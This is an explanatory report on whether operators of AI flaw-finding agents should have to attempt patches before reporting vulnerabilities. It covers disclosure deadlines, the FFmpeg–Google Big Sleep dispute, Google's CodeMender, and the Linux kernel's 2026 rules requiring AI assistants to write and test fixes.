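# Should AI agents that find software flaws have to attempt a patch before reporting them?

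## How software flaws are reported, and what a duty to attempt a patch could mean

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about security flaws in software, usually starting with those who can fix them and later telling everyone else. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files; other flaws are ordinary bugs. For decades, few people had the skill to find vulnerabilities, and disclosure customs developed around that scarcity. AI agents now find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers, the people who look after the software, can assess and fix them. Some maintainers want anyone who runs such an agent to include a patch with each report.

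### From discovery to installation

Daybook, an invented example, is a small open-source calendar program, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Its two maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project, are unpaid volunteers working in their spare time, as many maintainers are. Daybook lets users mark an appointment as private, so that colleagues see only the word "busy". A researcher notices that the weekly e-mail summary, which goes to the whole office, includes the titles of private appointments. This is a mild vulnerability because the program reveals information it should have kept from colleagues, whereas a misspelt weekday in the same e-mail would be just a bug.

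The researcher makes a private report, which means she writes to the maintainers and tells nobody else. To show that the flaw is real, she attaches a proof of concept (PoC), also known as a reproducer, which is an input or small program that makes the flaw appear. Hers is a sample calendar with one private appointment, whose title appears in the summary. The maintainers then triage the report, which means they decide whether it is true, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. They run the sample, see the title, and agree that Daybook had promised to hide it.

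The next step is the patch, or fix, a change to the code that should remove the flaw. The obvious patch makes the weekly summary skip private titles, which stops the proof of concept from working. But suppose the fault is in a shared routine that hands out appointments without checking the privacy mark, and that a monthly summary uses the same routine. The obvious patch then blocks only the known way of triggering the flaw, while a root-cause fix would repair the routine itself. A careless repair might also hide the titles from the calendar's owner. That would be a regression, in which a patch breaks something that worked or makes something insecure that was secure. The maintainers run the project's existing tests, called its regression suite, to catch regressions. They also write a new test with their own fix, to check that owners see the title and colleagues see "busy". This developer's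 test does not exist yet when the report arrives.

The maintainers release a new version and announce what was wrong with the old one. Public disclosure means telling the public that a flaw exists, with or without details. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately first and disclosing it publicly after a fix or an agreed deadline. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw keep it secret.

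Few users are safe at this point. Daybook is the original, or upstream, project. A Linux distribution packages it, and a company has built it into a product for schools. Each has to adopt the fix and make its own release, and then somebody at the school has to install it. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery and notes that applications with many open-source components face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because every component needs its own patch and re-release, in sequence.

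Software makers conventionally do most of the work of handling a reported flaw. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between finders and software makers, splits the process into six phases and lists who does what in each. The finder discovers the flaw and prepares the report. The "vendor", the guide's word for whoever created or maintains the product, checks the report, ranks it against other work and prepares the patch, sometimes with a coordinator's help. During the repair, the reporter only has to confirm the fix. Whoever runs the software installs the patch. A duty to attempt a patch would move part of the repair from the maintainers to the finder and leave the other tasks unchanged.

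### Why there are deadlines

An embargo protects users only if somebody is working on the fix. It also keeps users from pressing for one, because they do not know about the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, grew out of frustration with this. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some reports never led to a fix.

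The team's remedy was a 90-day deadline, which became the best-known convention in the field. If Daybook's maintainers release a fix on day 40, Project Zero publishes the technical details on day 70. Willis (2021) announced this 30-day wait for the team, to give users time to install the new version. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details anyway, unless the maintainers commit to shipping one within another 14 days. They can then get that grace period, but the details are published by day 120 at the latest. For a flaw that attackers already exploit, the deadline is seven days.

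In July 2025, Project Zero added a trial step to its reporting process (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces that it has done so, giving the project, the product and the dates but no technical details. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial.

Project Zero defends the deadline because it puts pressure on vendors, and because attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that defenders report, which makes a quiet delay unsafe. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities that the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the other 60 with no fix available. That is a good record, but the team concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. The figures describe well-documented reports from a famous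 sender, so they are a poor guide to what a volunteer project can do when hundreds of senders each attach a deadline.

### What flaw-finding agents changed

An autonomous flaw-finding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads code, guesses where the program fails, runs the program to test the guess, and writes up what it confirms, with little or no human direction. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. Some agents also write fixes. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to the paper Zorz summarises.

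At first, most of the reports that AI agents produced were worthless. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received two or three reports a week around 2024. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, which he attributes to "AI slop". Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, and most of them are correct. Different people now report the same bug every day, which Tarreau says never happened before.

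GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, offers a private channel for reporting flaws. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, the channel received about 550 reports a week in January 2026 and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. In October the company limited how many new reports a single account may file in a day, but did not publish the limit. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, took the limit as an admission that informed human judgment is now the scarce resource. At the end of November, Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, still described researchers as using the channel "at record scale".

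Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up with the number of published flaws. In June, FIRST, an international body of incident-response teams, raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the forecasters attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no broad decline in software quality. By 18 November, the year's count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

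The usefulness of a patch duty depends a good deal on where reports get stuck. In April 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure projects, said that many projects were completely blocked at triage, where one report can take hours to days. Kubernetes, which has a more developed process, was also starting to get blocked at the next stage, developing and releasing fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, gives the same hours-to-days estimate for judging a report, but he writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the fix itself is "usually quick" once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. A ready-made patch would therefore seem to help Kubernetes more than it would help curl.

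Attackers have the same tools, which makes every kind of delay riskier. Project Zero has long treated a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, because a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the change. Language models can speed up that reading. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting one flaw, found by an autonomous research agent, within four days of its publication. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article in which the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents make embargoes less effective because they can turn public clues into working attacks. The post *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, carried by the news digest OODA Loop, argues that the 90-day window suited a world of rare finders and slow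 attackers, and that projects should now patch every critical flaw immediately. A company with a security team could do that more easily than Daybook's two volunteers.

### The versions of the duty

A patch-attempt duty would require anyone who runs a flaw-finding agent to have it draft and test a fix before reporting a flaw. People who argue about this duty can have quite different versions of it in mind.

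They may disagree about timing without noticing it, because "before disclosure" can mean before the private report or before publication. If it means the private report, Daybook's maintainers hear nothing until the agent has finished trying to write a patch. If it means publication, they hear at once and the operator owes them a patch at some point during the embargo, so the duty doesn't delay the warning. The difference is slight for an operator with a single easy finding, but under the first reading an operator with several thousand findings queued might leave a serious one unreported for weeks.

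The duty could also vary in how much it requires of the operator. An operator could easily meet a duty merely to try with a worthless draft. A duty to test the patch lets the maintainers check that the proof of concept no longer works on the patched program and that the regression suite still passes. Yet the patch that stops only Daybook's weekly summary from printing private titles could pass both checks while the monthly summary still prints them. A duty to deliver a working fix would exclude that patch, but the maintainers decide what counts as working, and at the time of the report they have not written the developer's test that would settle it.

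In its guidance, CNCF advises finders to have their model produce an example fix, test that it solves the problem, and review everything themselves before they file. CNCF adds that maintainers, who know the code better, may well write a different fix. The only penalty in the guidance is for reports without a proof of concept, which get the lowest priority; reports without a patch are not penalized.

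The duty can also fall on different parties. An AI company could train its model to draft a fix whenever it finds a flaw. This would affect even operators who have never read a project's rules, though they could instruct the model otherwise or switch to another one. A project can make a patch a condition of reporting, as the Linux kernel's developers have done in their instructions for AI assistants, but this only influences people who want that project's attention. A legislature could place the duty on the companies that build or run agents, but would then need a way to check that the agents had attempted a patch.

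Finally, an agent may try and fail. If the rule allows for this, the operator can send the report with a note that the attempt failed, and perhaps why, but some operators will then declare failure after very little effort. A rule that requires a successful patch forbids reporting any flaw the agent cannot repair, and there is no reason to think those flaws are harmless.

The case for a duty starts with the knowledge and resources the finder already has. The agent that found Daybook's flaw has traced the code and has a working proof of concept, and its operator pays for the computing power, while the two volunteers have only their evenings to work on it. Having to change the code also makes the agent work out why it fails, which may expose a mistaken report before anyone else has to read it. Human finders often attempt fixes without being asked, and Project Zero's researchers regularly suggest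 patches. Wolf and Cochran (2026) make the demand in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for sustained investment in automated repair.

A duty to attempt a patch could make more work for maintainers when the patch is bad. Somebody has to review it, and finding the error in a wrong patch that looks right may take longer than the maintainers would have needed to write their own. Project Zero recalls several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, even with experienced people on both sides. If Stenberg is right about which work takes the most time, the duty would also relieve maintainers of the quicker part of the job and leave them the triage. And while the agent works on its patch, users stay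 exposed to a flaw that the maintainers don't know about. The daily duplicate reports on the kernel list suggest that another agent can find the same flaw, and its operator may not intend to report it.

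## FFmpeg and Google's Big Sleep: the demand that finders send fixes

The best-known demand for patches came from FFmpeg, an open-source toolkit for reading, converting and playing audio and video. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and VLC all use it. Volunteers write almost all of the code, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. In autumn 2025 the project publicly objected that Google's agent Big Sleep was reporting flaws without supplying fixes.

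Google had been looking for flaws in FFmpeg for more than a decade by then. Its researchers used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed files to see which make it fail. Google (2014) recalls taking the first results to Michael Niedermayer, then FFmpeg's maintainer, who submitted the first fix in January 2012. Over two years, several dozen rounds of fuzzing led to more than a thousand fixes. Google now fuzzes FFmpeg continuously through its OSS-Fuzz service, and in 2025 Niedermayer was still fixing the flaws Google's tools found.

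### One flaw, repaired in a day

In early August 2025, Google announced Big Sleep's first twenty vulnerabilities. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists FFmpeg and the image-processing program ImageMagick among the affected projects. The flaw at the centre of the dispute came later, in a report dated 20 August. It was in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format that LucasArts used for its games in the 1990s. A malformed file could make the decoder write a few bytes into memory it had already released, a flaw known as a use-after-free. The program may have started using that memory for something else, and attackers can sometimes use the resulting damage to take control of it.

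FFmpeg had a fix within about a day. Niedermayer (2025), in *[PATCH] ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)*, posted three small changes on 21 August and credited Big Sleep with the discovery. Manuel Lauss, the volunteer who writes the Smush decoder, replaced one of the three with his own version. The fix entered the main code that night, according to a mirror of FFmpeg's change log at remotebranch.eu.

FFmpeg complained publicly two months later. On 17 October, its X account posted that the project took security extremely seriously, "but fixes are written by volunteers", according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. Later that month the account asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to "run AI to find security issues in people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix them. The maintainers also called the finding "CVE slop", meaning an entry that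 pads the CVE catalogue but contains little useful information.

By November, most retellings made the flaw sound trivial. TechSpot called it a medium-impact bug that affected only the opening frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a Star Wars game, and It's FOSS put the number at 10 to 20 frames. That figure matches Lauss's note on a different feature, a slight blur around the edge of an opening in the picture. Lauss (2025), in *avcodec/sanm*, had left the blur out in March because he could see no difference without it, and he added it to the decoder on 4 November, long after the flaw was repaired. The flaw was in code he had written for the first *Rebel Assault* to store a frame and show it again later, so somebody probably confused it with the blur.

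The flaw was also more serious than the retellings suggest. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), the entry Google filed in the CVE catalogue, warns that FFmpeg could trigger the flaw just by checking whether a file was in the Smush format, so a victim would not have needed to own the game. Google scored the severity at 8.7 out of 10, which counts as high, but rated an attack as difficult. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation.

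But very few people ever had the faulty code. Although the format was old, the feature was only five months old. Lauss (2025), in *[PATCH 00/12] avcodec/sanm* had proposed the feature in March, in a set of twelve patches that made almost all the videos in *Rebel Assault* playable. Google's entry lists FFmpeg versions from 7.1.1 onwards as vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734*, a page on the Linux distribution's security tracker, instead traces the flaw to a change made for version 8.0, and shows that 8.0 also included the repair. If Debian's more specific account is right, no numbered release ever contained the flaw, and only people running FFmpeg's unfinished development code were at risk. In that case, Big Sleep caught a potentially serious flaw before it reached ordinary users, which is about the best result a flaw-finding agent can have.

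### Why a notice felt like pressure

Google began its trial of early notices, which it calls Reporting Transparency, three weeks before the Smush report. The notices appear about a week after the private report, but a Google spokesperson told iTnews that time zones and publication reviews could shift the date (*Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*).

The public table in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) gives only the names and dates, a reference number and whether the recipient has asked for a grace period. The Record counted six flaws on the first day: two in Microsoft Windows, one in a Dolby decoder and three in BigWave, which appeared to be one of Google's own internal products.

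The notices are meant for companies that build other people's code into their products. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", the time between the original project fixing a flaw and those companies adopting the fix. Companies that know a report exists can watch for the fix and press for it. This reasoning fits FFmpeg well, since many products include it, but not the Smush flaw, because a fix existed within a week and, according to Debian, no release needed it.

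The public learns from a notice that the volunteers' project has a flaw and when their deadline expires, but not how bad the flaw is or that nobody is paid to fix it. A company can assign an engineer. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes the FFmpeg volunteers as working to a deadline and under public scrutiny, with no ready-made patches from Google. Willis concedes that the policy may bring some vendors "unwelcome noise and attention", but he means vendors with no downstream products, a group that doesn't include FFmpeg. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) says he has mixed feelings about the change.

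The deadline can't have caused much trouble in the Smush case, since the repair took one day out of ninety. The number of reports is a better explanation. The change log shows that Niedermayer added security fixes to this one decoder, which handles the videos of a few old games, on six different days between 28 July and 21 August. Google's tools had found all of these faults. Four of the fixes answered reports from OSS-Fuzz and two answered reports from Big Sleep.

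Two of the six fixes broke genuine game videos. On 13 August, Niedermayer added a safety check for a fault, noting that he had not managed to reproduce it. He added another check four days later. Lauss (2025), in *[PATCH] avcodec/sanm* reported on 19 August that the first check had broken videos from *Mysteries of the Sith* and the second had broken videos from *Rebel Assault*. Some videos in the published games refer to data outside the edges of the picture, so a check that rejects every such reference also rejects genuine files. Lauss's replacements reached the main code on 9 October.

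An expert who had worked on FFmpeg for well over a decade introduced these regressions, and an agent could easily have proposed the same two checks, which look sensible and stop the malformed file. Lauss noticed the regressions because he had the game videos and played them. A patch from Google would have saved Niedermayer some evenings of work, but someone like Lauss would still have had to test it.

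### The case for each side

FFmpeg argues that the burden of fixing these flaws should fall on Google. Google makes money from products that use FFmpeg, employs security engineers, and chose to point an agent at an obscure decoder. Each report it sends takes up the time of someone who did not ask for it and earns nothing from it. A commenter on Slashdot (2025) added that when Google publishes an unfixed FFmpeg flaw after 90 days, it discloses a hole in its own software that it never tried to repair. That is a fair point wherever Google's products include the affected part of FFmpeg.

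The researchers answer that the flaw exists no matter who finds it. If Google stopped looking, users would be no safer, and an attacker with a similar agent might find the flaw first. According to TechSpot, Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told critics that finding and publishing flaws is a public good. Other reports from the same period support his argument better than the Smush flaw does. Debian's *CVE-2025-59731* covers another FFmpeg flaw from Google's tracker, one that had been in FFmpeg releases since version 4.4. Debian had to send security updates to users of two of its own releases. Those users had an interest in knowing about the flaw, whether or not Google had a patch ready.

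Google can also point out that it has paid for years of fuzzing that a volunteer project could hardly afford, and that it had been sending fixes to open-source projects for months before FFmpeg complained. But fuzzing mostly produces more bug reports, and FFmpeg already had enough of those.

The two arguments are mostly compatible. The technology site The New Stack summed up FFmpeg's demand in the headline "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". FFmpeg has a strong case for asking Google for help, but a weak one for asking it to stop reporting bugs, because that would leave users exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about. Google could meet the complaint by reporting at once and sending a patch a few days later. Unlike a patch, money could also pay for the hours that Niedermayer spends judging reports and Lauss spends replaying old games.

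### CodeMender, Google's patch-writing agent

Google was already building an agent that could supply the missing patches. It announced CodeMender on 6 October 2025, the day the Smush flaw entered the CVE catalogue and eleven days before FFmpeg's post. By then, open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's fixes, including some for projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code, according to Popa and Flynn (2025) in *Introducing CodeMender*. They don't say how many patches maintainers rejected, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated, or how many of the 72 repaired flaws that Big Sleep had found.

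CodeMender first looks for the root cause, using a debugger and a code search tool. In one of Google's examples, the crash report pointed to a write past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines.

To test its patch, the agent then fuzzes the patched program, runs the old and new versions on the same inputs to compare the results (differential testing), and uses solvers that can prove or refute logical statements about the code. A separate tool based on a language model compares the old and new code to look for regressions. If it finds one, CodeMender revises the patch. Only patches that pass go to Google's researchers, who in October 2025 were reviewing every one before submitting it to a project.

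Differential testing could have caught the two checks that broke the game videos, but only if someone had supplied the videos for the test. A security patch has to change how the program handles malicious files without changing how it handles any others. Some genuine Smush files look malicious, and without examples of them an agent has little reason to suspect that its patch is too strict.

CodeMender also rewrites code before anyone has reported a flaw in it. Google used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert checks against reading or writing outside a block of memory. In 2023, attackers broke into iPhones using a libwebp flaw that let them write outside a block of memory. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. A duty to attempt a patch once a flaw is found would not require this preventive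 work, though the work could spare maintainers many reports.

In July 2026, Google began offering CodeMender to its cloud customers as a preview. In *Now in preview*, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) describe a version that finds flaws as well as fixing them. It confirms a suspected flaw by building a working attack and running it in an isolated environment that the customer controls. It writes and tests a patch only after that confirmation. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* explains that a language model then checks whether the patched program still does everything it should, and that a developer must approve any change before it enters the customer's code. Google reserves a version using its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model for governments and a small group of trusted partners.

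For these customers, a confirmed flaw now comes with a tested patch. The agent can also scan the open-source code they depend on, but they decide whether to send the patch to the original project. Neither 2026 publication gives a newer count of accepted fixes than the 72 from October 2025.

Google's reporting rules have changed less than its tools. In March 2026, Google Project Zero still listed the early notices as a trial and kept the same 90-day deadline. Its standard procedure was still to send the project "a detailed technical description of the issue", and it did not commit to including a patch.

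## The Linux kernel's rule that an AI assistant must write a fix

The Linux kernel's developers now require a patch from any AI assistant that finds a bug in their code, whether or not the bug is a vulnerability. Google's researchers, by contrast, choose whether to send a patch with a report. The kernel developers introduced their requirement in two steps during 2026, starting from a guide in which they welcomed fixes but did not require them.

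### From "highly desirable" to "not optional"

Until spring 2026, the Linux kernel's guide to reporting vulnerabilities, *Security bugs*, listed the affected versions, a description, a reproducer and any special conditions as "absolutely necessary", and a proposed fix as only "highly desirable". The guide argued that anybody who has traced a bug through the source code has usually studied it long enough to know how to fix it. It also argued that a tested fix would save maintainers a lot of time, even if they wrote a different one, because it would help them understand the bug.

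That argument depended on a human having spent a long time on the code. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, traces the dispute over AI-written patches to June 2025, when the developer Sasha Levin described at a conference how he had used a language model to write one. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was among those surprised to learn this. In December, a proposal titled *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* offered the first version of a page of instructions for AI tools, including a label for patches written with AI help.

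Andrew Morton, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, wrote on 9 January that he had not yet seen language models produce useful kernel changes, although AI looked useful for finding bugs (Morton, 2026, *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*). If an AI-generated bug report arrived as a code fix, he would be grateful for the report, delete the e-mail and fix the bug in the usual way. A compulsory patch would therefore give a maintainer like him only an indirect description of the bug. He said he didn't hold his view strongly, and he advised his colleagues to wait for a real problem before writing strict rules.

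Opinion shifted quickly that spring. By late March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, was saying that AI tools found real bugs. In Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), he said developers used them mostly to review code but also to generate some patches. He had tried an AI tool himself with what he called "a really stupid prompt". According to press coverage reposted by the link blog skybrian, the tool returned 60 problems with a fix for each, and about a third were wrong.

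Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's private security list, wrote the first text that asked reporters for AI-written fixes. In the remarks on the list's growth that Willison quotes, he also said the team had needed to bring in more maintainers. On 26 April, in *Documentation: security-bugs*, Tarreau (2026) proposed new sections for the reporting guide, which he said were based on recent discussions on the list.

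The section on AI covers five points. Tarreau wants reports to be short, in plain text, and free of speculation about what an attacker might do. Reporters should have their tool produce a reproducer and test it thoroughly. They should also have it propose a fix, and test that too, "before reporting the problem". Anyone who disregards these points risks having the report ignored, which is about the only penalty an open-source project can impose on a stranger.

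Tarreau wants the fix for a different reason than the one in the older guide. He writes that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. If so, the patch may be more useful to a maintainer than the analysis around it. He also observes that reports are usually good enough when the reporter has verified both the problem and the fix. That may be partly because careful people are more likely to test a fix, so the observation doesn't show that requiring a careless reporter to attach one would improve the report.

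He says that if nobody can test a fix because it needs rare hardware or an almost extinct network protocol, the bug probably isn't a security matter. He adds that if one person maintains a file and nobody has changed it for over a year, it probably has hardly any users, and an unimportant report about it would waste that person's time. This second test would not have justified staying silent about FFmpeg's Smush decoder, because Lauss was still adding code to it even though the format was old.

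The requirement to write a fix caused little argument. Kroah-Hartman (2026) answered the first version with "Nice addition!" and his formal approval. In the third version, posted on 9 May, Tarreau listed the changes he had made in response to comments, which concerned wording and secrecy. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the series on 12 May, and it became part of Linux 7.1.

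By 10 August 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* included a stricter procedure for finding and fixing bugs, with an instruction to write a fix followed by "This part is not optional". The procedure was probably absent on 1 July. A change to the page from that day, preserved in *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from the automated kernel-testing service syzbot, shows the page ending before the point where the procedure now begins.

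Tarreau's section is also written for people, advising them what to ask of a tool, while the summer procedure tells the tool itself what it must do. Tarreau had seen the appeal of instructing tools directly in May, when he remarked that they seemed "pretty good at swallowing our doc updates" and mostly followed instructions the developers put in the documentation. An assistant may read the reporting guide even if its operator never has.

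### The assistant's procedure

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to check the kernel's driver for a temperature sensor, and the assistant suspects that the driver sometimes reads one entry past the end of a list. The kernel's procedure has nine steps. The assistant must first read all the documentation on how the kernel is developed, without relying on keyword searches. It then notes exactly which version of the code it is examining and looks for the bug.

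Once the assistant suspects a bug, it tries to write a reproducer, unless the bug is trivial. For the sensor driver, that might be a short program that makes the driver read the missing entry. If the bug then appears not to be real, the assistant stops. The developers say that many of the unverified reports they receive are invalid, and that they may ignore a report without a reproducer.

The assistant must then write a fix, which for the sensor driver might be a check that the entry exists. It builds the kernel with the fix and runs the reproducer again, or repeats its whole analysis. If the fix fails, the assistant drops it and tries another. The fix must also build without new warnings and pass checkpatch.pl, a script that checks kernel patches for style errors and common mistakes.

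The assistant then records the working fix as a commit, a saved change to the code, and explains the problem and the solution. The commit also needs a "Fixes" tag naming the earlier commit that introduced the bug. The assistant may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify that, and whoever does takes full responsibility for the patch.

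In the remaining steps, the assistant looks up the right maintainers and lists anything it could not do. It also consults the kernel's threat model, which describes what the kernel is supposed to protect against, to determine whether the sensor bug is a vulnerability. The assistant leaves everything for the human to review, because it "must never send anything itself".

The developers justify the compulsory fix by claiming that, except in a few very rare cases, "an AI assistant able to find a ...". This is plausible for the sensor driver, where anyone who sees the missing check can add it, but less so for a bug caused by two parts of the kernel relying on different assumptions, since the assistant would have to know which assumption the rest of the code depends on. The developers give no figures. Kroah-Hartman's 60 results suggest that wrong answers were common in early 2026, though he used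 a crude prompt and models have improved since. Off-by-1 Labs later tested the claim more directly, with 6,080 AI patches for six flaws.

They also want the assistant to write the fix in the same session in which it found the bug. A language model works from the text of its current session, which by then includes the code it has read and the reasoning that led it to the bug. A new session would have to reconstruct all of that. The older guide makes a similar argument about human reporters. The drawback is that any mistake the assistant made about the bug will carry over into the fix.

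The verification step might not catch such a mistake. A patch as narrow as the obvious one for Daybook would stop the reproducer from working. If the assistant repeats its analysis instead of running a reproducer, the model that wrote the fix also judges it. The step does not mention the kernel's existing tests, although the document calls its procedure a minimum and other kernel documents cover testing patches. The safety checks that broke FFmpeg's game videos could have passed this verification step.

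The procedure doesn't clearly cover an assistant that cannot write a fix at all. An assistant that couldn't build or test a fix, or couldn't produce a reproducer, must say so plainly in its report, because maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. The procedure mentions very rare cases, which implies that a report can still go ahead without any fix, but an assistant that followed the text literally might keep discarding fixes and never report the bug.

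The order of the steps could also delay a warning about a serious flaw, because the assistant considers whether the bug is a vulnerability only at the end, after the fix. That judgment is not always simple. Safin (2026) objected in June that the threat model's promise of a "fair share" of the machine's resources could lead a reader to conclude that any unfairness in how the kernel divides processor time is a security bug to report in private. He assumed that Tarreau had not meant this.

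### Why AI-found bugs count as public

The kernel's developers have always kept embargoes short. Under the older reporting guide, they released a fix as soon as it was ready unless the reporter or an affected party asked for a delay. The delay could last up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. It began once a robust fix existed, whereas Project Zero's 90 days begin with the report.

On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decision on what goes into it, proposed abandoning secrecy for bugs found with AI. He argued in the exchange with Tarreau that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is not secret, because anyone else with those tools can find it too. The private list exists only to handle secrets, and keeping other bugs there makes them harder to deal with. Torvalds saw no reason to do that to bugs that might affect security.

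People who report bugs privately can't see each other's messages, so they can't tell whether someone has already reported the same bug. A Slashdot headline that month quoted Torvalds calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". In his notes for a test version of Linux 7.1, summarised in Linux Compatible's *Linux Kernel 7.1 rc4 Brings Driver Fixes and a Blunt Warning*, he complained of AI scanners sending identical findings through private lists.

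Tarreau thought Torvalds was "only 99.9%" right. He had used AI tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, and he knew that the result depended on how the user worked with the tool, and even more on luck. He wanted an exception for people whose work nobody else was likely to have repeated, but he did not know how to word it. He had also seen up to three reports of the same bug within two days, and he admitted that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. The next day, another kernel developer, Peter Zijlstra (2026), suggested that anybody who had built a complete exploit could keep using the private list, because he thought it was fine to publish a reproducer that crashes the kernel, but not a complete exploit.

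The final wording is stricter than either of them had suggested. Under the text Tarreau posted on 8 May, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think it isn't. His reason was that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day. Only the reproducer stays private. According to Slashdot's summary of the new documents, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, a reporter should mention that a reproducer exists and share it privately.

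The duplicates are good evidence that many AI-found bugs are easy to find, but the security team can count duplicates only among the bugs that people report. A bug that took one person weeks to find with an AI tool looks much the same when reported as one that a dozen people are about to send, and the rule treats both alike. A public report of the harder bug reveals a flaw that attackers might not have found for months. Torvalds accepts that risk because he thinks such cases are rare and secrecy slows the repair. People on the oss-security mailing list, where many projects discuss vulnerabilities, have argued over the same trade-off.

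The treat-as-public rule makes the demand for a fix more reasonable in the kernel than elsewhere. Under an embargo, the patch can follow the report while the flaw is still secret. A reporter who follows the kernel's rule tells maintainers and attackers about the flaw in the same message. If that message includes a working fix, maintainers can review it immediately, and users spend less time exposed to a publicly known flaw. FFmpeg's maintainers could not use this argument against Google, because Google reports flaws to them privately.

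It also makes keeping the reproducer private less effective, since a public fix alone reveals much of the flaw. Withholding the reproducer mainly stops people who could not write one themselves.

The developers have kept to this approach. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 30 November in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that Linux 7.4 has a revised guide with rules for first-time reports, follow-ups and fixes for AI-found bugs. Rudra (2026) writes in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that these bugs go through the public process with no embargo.

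### A flood of fixes

Torvalds publishes a test version of the next kernel, called a release candidate, about once a week. The candidates normally shrink as the release approaches, but in summer 2026 they did not. He called the sixth candidate for Linux 7.2 huge and thought it had more commits than any sixth candidate in years, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. A week later, on 9 August, he described the seventh as "the new normal", with many of its fixes coming from reviews by AI tools.

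It is unclear whether humans or AI tools wrote those fixes. TechRadar reports that AI tools find the bugs and humans fix them, but Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* mentions "lots of AI patches" in the networking code of the same release candidate. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the kernel.

On 8 November, Torvalds released the second candidate for Linux 7.4 and wrote that various AI fixes had driven much of it. He added that he would probably stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted". He didn't identify the tools or the patches, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). The candidate was also large because it contained code that Torvalds had been too busy to include in the first one.

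The most encouraging news came from BPF, a part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. Its lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, told Torvalds that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* changed this to more "AI-written fixes" than bug reports, but Torvalds's sentence about BPF covers all fixes, whoever wrote them. If fixes are outpacing reports, that could be because BPF's developers are working faster or because fewer reports are coming in.

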